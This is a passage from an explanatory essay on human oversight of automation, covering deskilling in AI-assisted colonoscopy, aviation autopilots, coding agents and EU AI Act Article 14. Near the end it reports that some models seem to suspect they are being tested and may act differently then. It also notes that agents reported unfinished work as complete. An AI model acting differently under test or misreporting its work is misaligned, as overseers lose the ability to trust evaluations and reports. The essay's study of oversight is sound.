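A developer on a real project may know things that neither the testers nor the software did, such as which folder holds the only copy of a customer's records. In Anthropic's study of 400,000 sessions, expertise in the subject of the task made the most difference after something had gone wrong. Experts still reached a verified success in 15 percent of troubled sessions, compared with 4 percent for novices. Novices gave up on 19 percent of theirs, compared with 5 to 7 percent for everyone else. An AI model rated users' expertise from the transcripts, so it may have counted a user who sounded confident as an expert.

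### Doctors' detection rates with and without AI

In AI-assisted colonoscopy, the doctor guides a camera through the bowel while software marks possible growths on the screen. An important measure of a doctor's work is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma (a growth that can turn into cancer).

Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced AI software for colonoscopy in late 2021 and then used it only on some days. They compared 795 examinations done without AI in the three months before the software was introduced with 648 done without AI in the three months after. The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

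The adenoma detection rate without AI fell from 28.4 to 22.4 percent. The 95 percent confidence interval for the drop runs from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, so the drop was probably not due to chance, but its size is uncertain. After adjustment for patients' age and sex, the odds of finding an adenoma were 31 percent lower.

Something other than the AI may have caused the drop. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI at Queen Mary University of London, noted that the number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382, including those done with AI. He suggested that the doctors may have been more tired or hurried as a result. Budzyń and colleagues explain that Poland had suspended its screening programme, which freed the centres to take more patients from their waiting lists. They had no data on how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel, which would have helped to show whether the doctors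 were rushing.

The largest drops were at the two centres with the highest initial rates, as expected if those rates had been unusually high by chance. The average number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, hardly changed. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of deskilling only in this study and called it an early signal.

A later trial found no such decline. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors in Norway through 5,013 colonoscopies performed before they had AI, while they used it, and after it was taken away. The researchers counted examinations that found a polyp of at least five millimetres, so the Norwegian rates in the table are not directly comparable with the Polish ones.

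| | Before AI | With AI | Without AI, after its introduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polish doctors | 28.4% | 25.3% | 22.4% |
| Norwegian doctors, experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Norwegian doctors, less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

In Norway, the only statistically significant change was that less experienced doctors improved while they had AI. For experienced doctors, the results are compatible with odds of detection from 24 percent lower to 12 percent higher after they no longer had AI, so a moderate decline remains possible.

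The timing may explain the different results. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss may fade once doctors stop using AI. If so, the Polish doctors probably still knew how to find adenomas, but may have looked less hard because they were used to help. That is closer to complacency than to the fading of pilots' navigation skills.

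The distinction affects the choice of remedy. Practice restores a lost skill, but the Polish doctors were already practicing on the days without AI. Hospitals might do better to track each doctor's detection rate on those days separately, so that they can spot a decline within months. Nobody has yet shown that this works. Yuichi Mori, who took part in both studies, told Scientific American that "there is no established solution against deskilling right now".

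### Which case resembles the cockpit, and which the car

A developer using a coding agent is in much the same position as a driver using driving automation. Anyone can subscribe without a licence or a test. Most of the checking falls to one person, and the agent works well enough that checking feels unnecessary. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, only 21 percent of developers relied on a colleague to review the agent's code, and 38 percent relied on automated tests. Automated tests add less protection if the agent wrote them, because the same misunderstanding can affect both the code and the tests.

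A developer has a great advantage over a driver because an agent can stop and wait without danger. On complex tasks, Claude Code paused to ask for clarification more often than people interrupted it. Like a Level 3 car's request for the driver to take over, these pauses can only flag problems the software has detected.

Colonoscopy is closer to the cockpit because the doctors are trained professionals who still do the main task themselves, and someone records how well they do it. A doctor could start to wait for the marker on the screen, much as some pilots wait for the altitude chime before making their callout.

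The comparison with supervision starts to break down when software marks possible growths for a doctor to judge, because the machine is checking the person. Wiener and Curry would have called this automated monitoring. The doctor has to judge each mark, but the greater danger is a growth that both the doctor and the software miss. No crash or error message follows, so the mistake may be discovered years later or never.

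### What Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of "high-risk" systems, which include those used in hiring, credit scoring and medical devices. It would usually not cover an ordinary coding agent.

The article does not apply yet. According to the European Parliament's timeline *AI Act* (2025, last updated October 2026), it will apply from 2 December 2027 to listed uses such as hiring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products, which would include colonoscopy software that counts as high-risk. Lawmakers postponed both dates in 2026, partly because the technical standards were late. By October, only one of the standards for high-risk systems had appeared, and it covered quality management.

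The table lists the main duties in the European Commission's *Article 14*, as amended in 2026, alongside what happened when aviation relied on similar measures.

| What the law requires | What aviation's record suggests |
|---|---|
| Overseers can understand the system's limits, interpret its output and detect anomalies | Necessary, but trained pilots looked straight at a wrong mode display without recognising it |
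| Overseers can remain aware of their tendency to rely on the system too much | Weak by itself; experts become complacent too |
| Overseers can disregard or override the output | Works only if they dare to; some first officers keep quiet |
| Overseers can stop the system, which comes to a halt in a safe state | Valuable where a safe state exists; an aircraft in flight has none |
| Two competent people separately confirm a biometric identification | Useful, but less so if both rely on the same picture |

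The duty to provide a safe stop is the strongest of these. It matches Bainbridge's advice to shut a process down where that is simple and cheap, and most office software can meet this duty. The two-person rule is strong too, but it covers only remote biometric identification, and national or EU law can exempt police and border authorities.

The duty concerning awareness is the weakest. *Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, argues that the law's focus on the companies that supply AI does not adequately address how design and context cause over-reliance. The crash in Tempe supports that view, since the operator knew the rule on phone use but worked alone with little supervision. However, another part of the Act requires organisations that use high-risk AI to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

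Article 14 lacks three of the six features. It does not specify how much time an overseer must have, whether overseers should practise without the system, or whether anyone must measure how many errors they catch. It does require in general terms that oversight match the risk, the system's autonomy and the context, and standards could fill the gaps under that requirement. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes possible tests, from simple checklists to costly experiments on whether oversight works.

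Aviation's record favours experiments over checklists. For a hiring system, the equivalent of an autopilot failure test would be to insert known errors into a recruiter's ordinary work without warning and count how many the recruiter catches at a normal pace. A checklist would confirm only that an override button exists, just as cut-out switches existed on the 737 MAX.

Anthropic opposes rules that would require a person to approve every action, arguing that they add friction without necessarily making anyone safer. The company has a commercial interest in this position because it sells agents that run with less supervision, but its approval figures support it. Article 14 does not require approval of every action either.

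### Where autopilots are a poor guide

An autopilot has a narrow task with a visible target. If the crew sets 13,000 feet and the aircraft levels off at 13,400, the display shows both numbers. A developer who asks an agent to make a website faster has no similar number to show whether the new code is also secure, complete and easy to maintain. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 51 percent of developers said it was hard to spot problems in code that looked plausible, and 41 percent said they often found missing or broken parts in work the agent had reported as finished.

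Many errors by AI agents have no visible effect at first, like the omitted checks that airline crews almost never caught. Software is relatively easy to check, as Anthropic points out, because people can run it and see whether it works. Checking a legal argument or a diagnosis may take as much expertise as producing one.

An autopilot does not respond to being watched, so a fault that engineers reproduce on a test flight should behave the same way with passengers on board. AI developers, however, have reported that some models' outputs express suspicion of being tested. If a model acts differently when it appears to be in a test, good test results may not carry over to ordinary use. Deliberately adding errors to a person's work would still test the person, but it could not show how often the model makes such errors by itself. Records from ordinary use therefore matter more for AI agents than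 for autopilots, yet only 20 percent of the surveyed developers logged or audited what their agents did.

An airliner has two pilots for one autopilot, while one person may supervise several AI agents at once. Suppose each agent needs help every 30 minutes on average, and each problem takes three minutes to solve. One agent then takes up 10 percent of the supervisor's time. Five agents take up half of it, so roughly half of their requests arrive while the supervisor is busy with another one, and ten agents take up all of it.

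A waiting agent causes only delay. The greater problem is work that goes wrong without the agent asking for help. Competing tasks encourage complacency, and every additional agent is another task. In the survey, 58 percent of developers found it very or extremely demanding to keep track of changes across files, sessions or agents. A supervisor who answers requests in the order they arrive will spend the day on agents that have detected a problem and may never check the work of those that have not.
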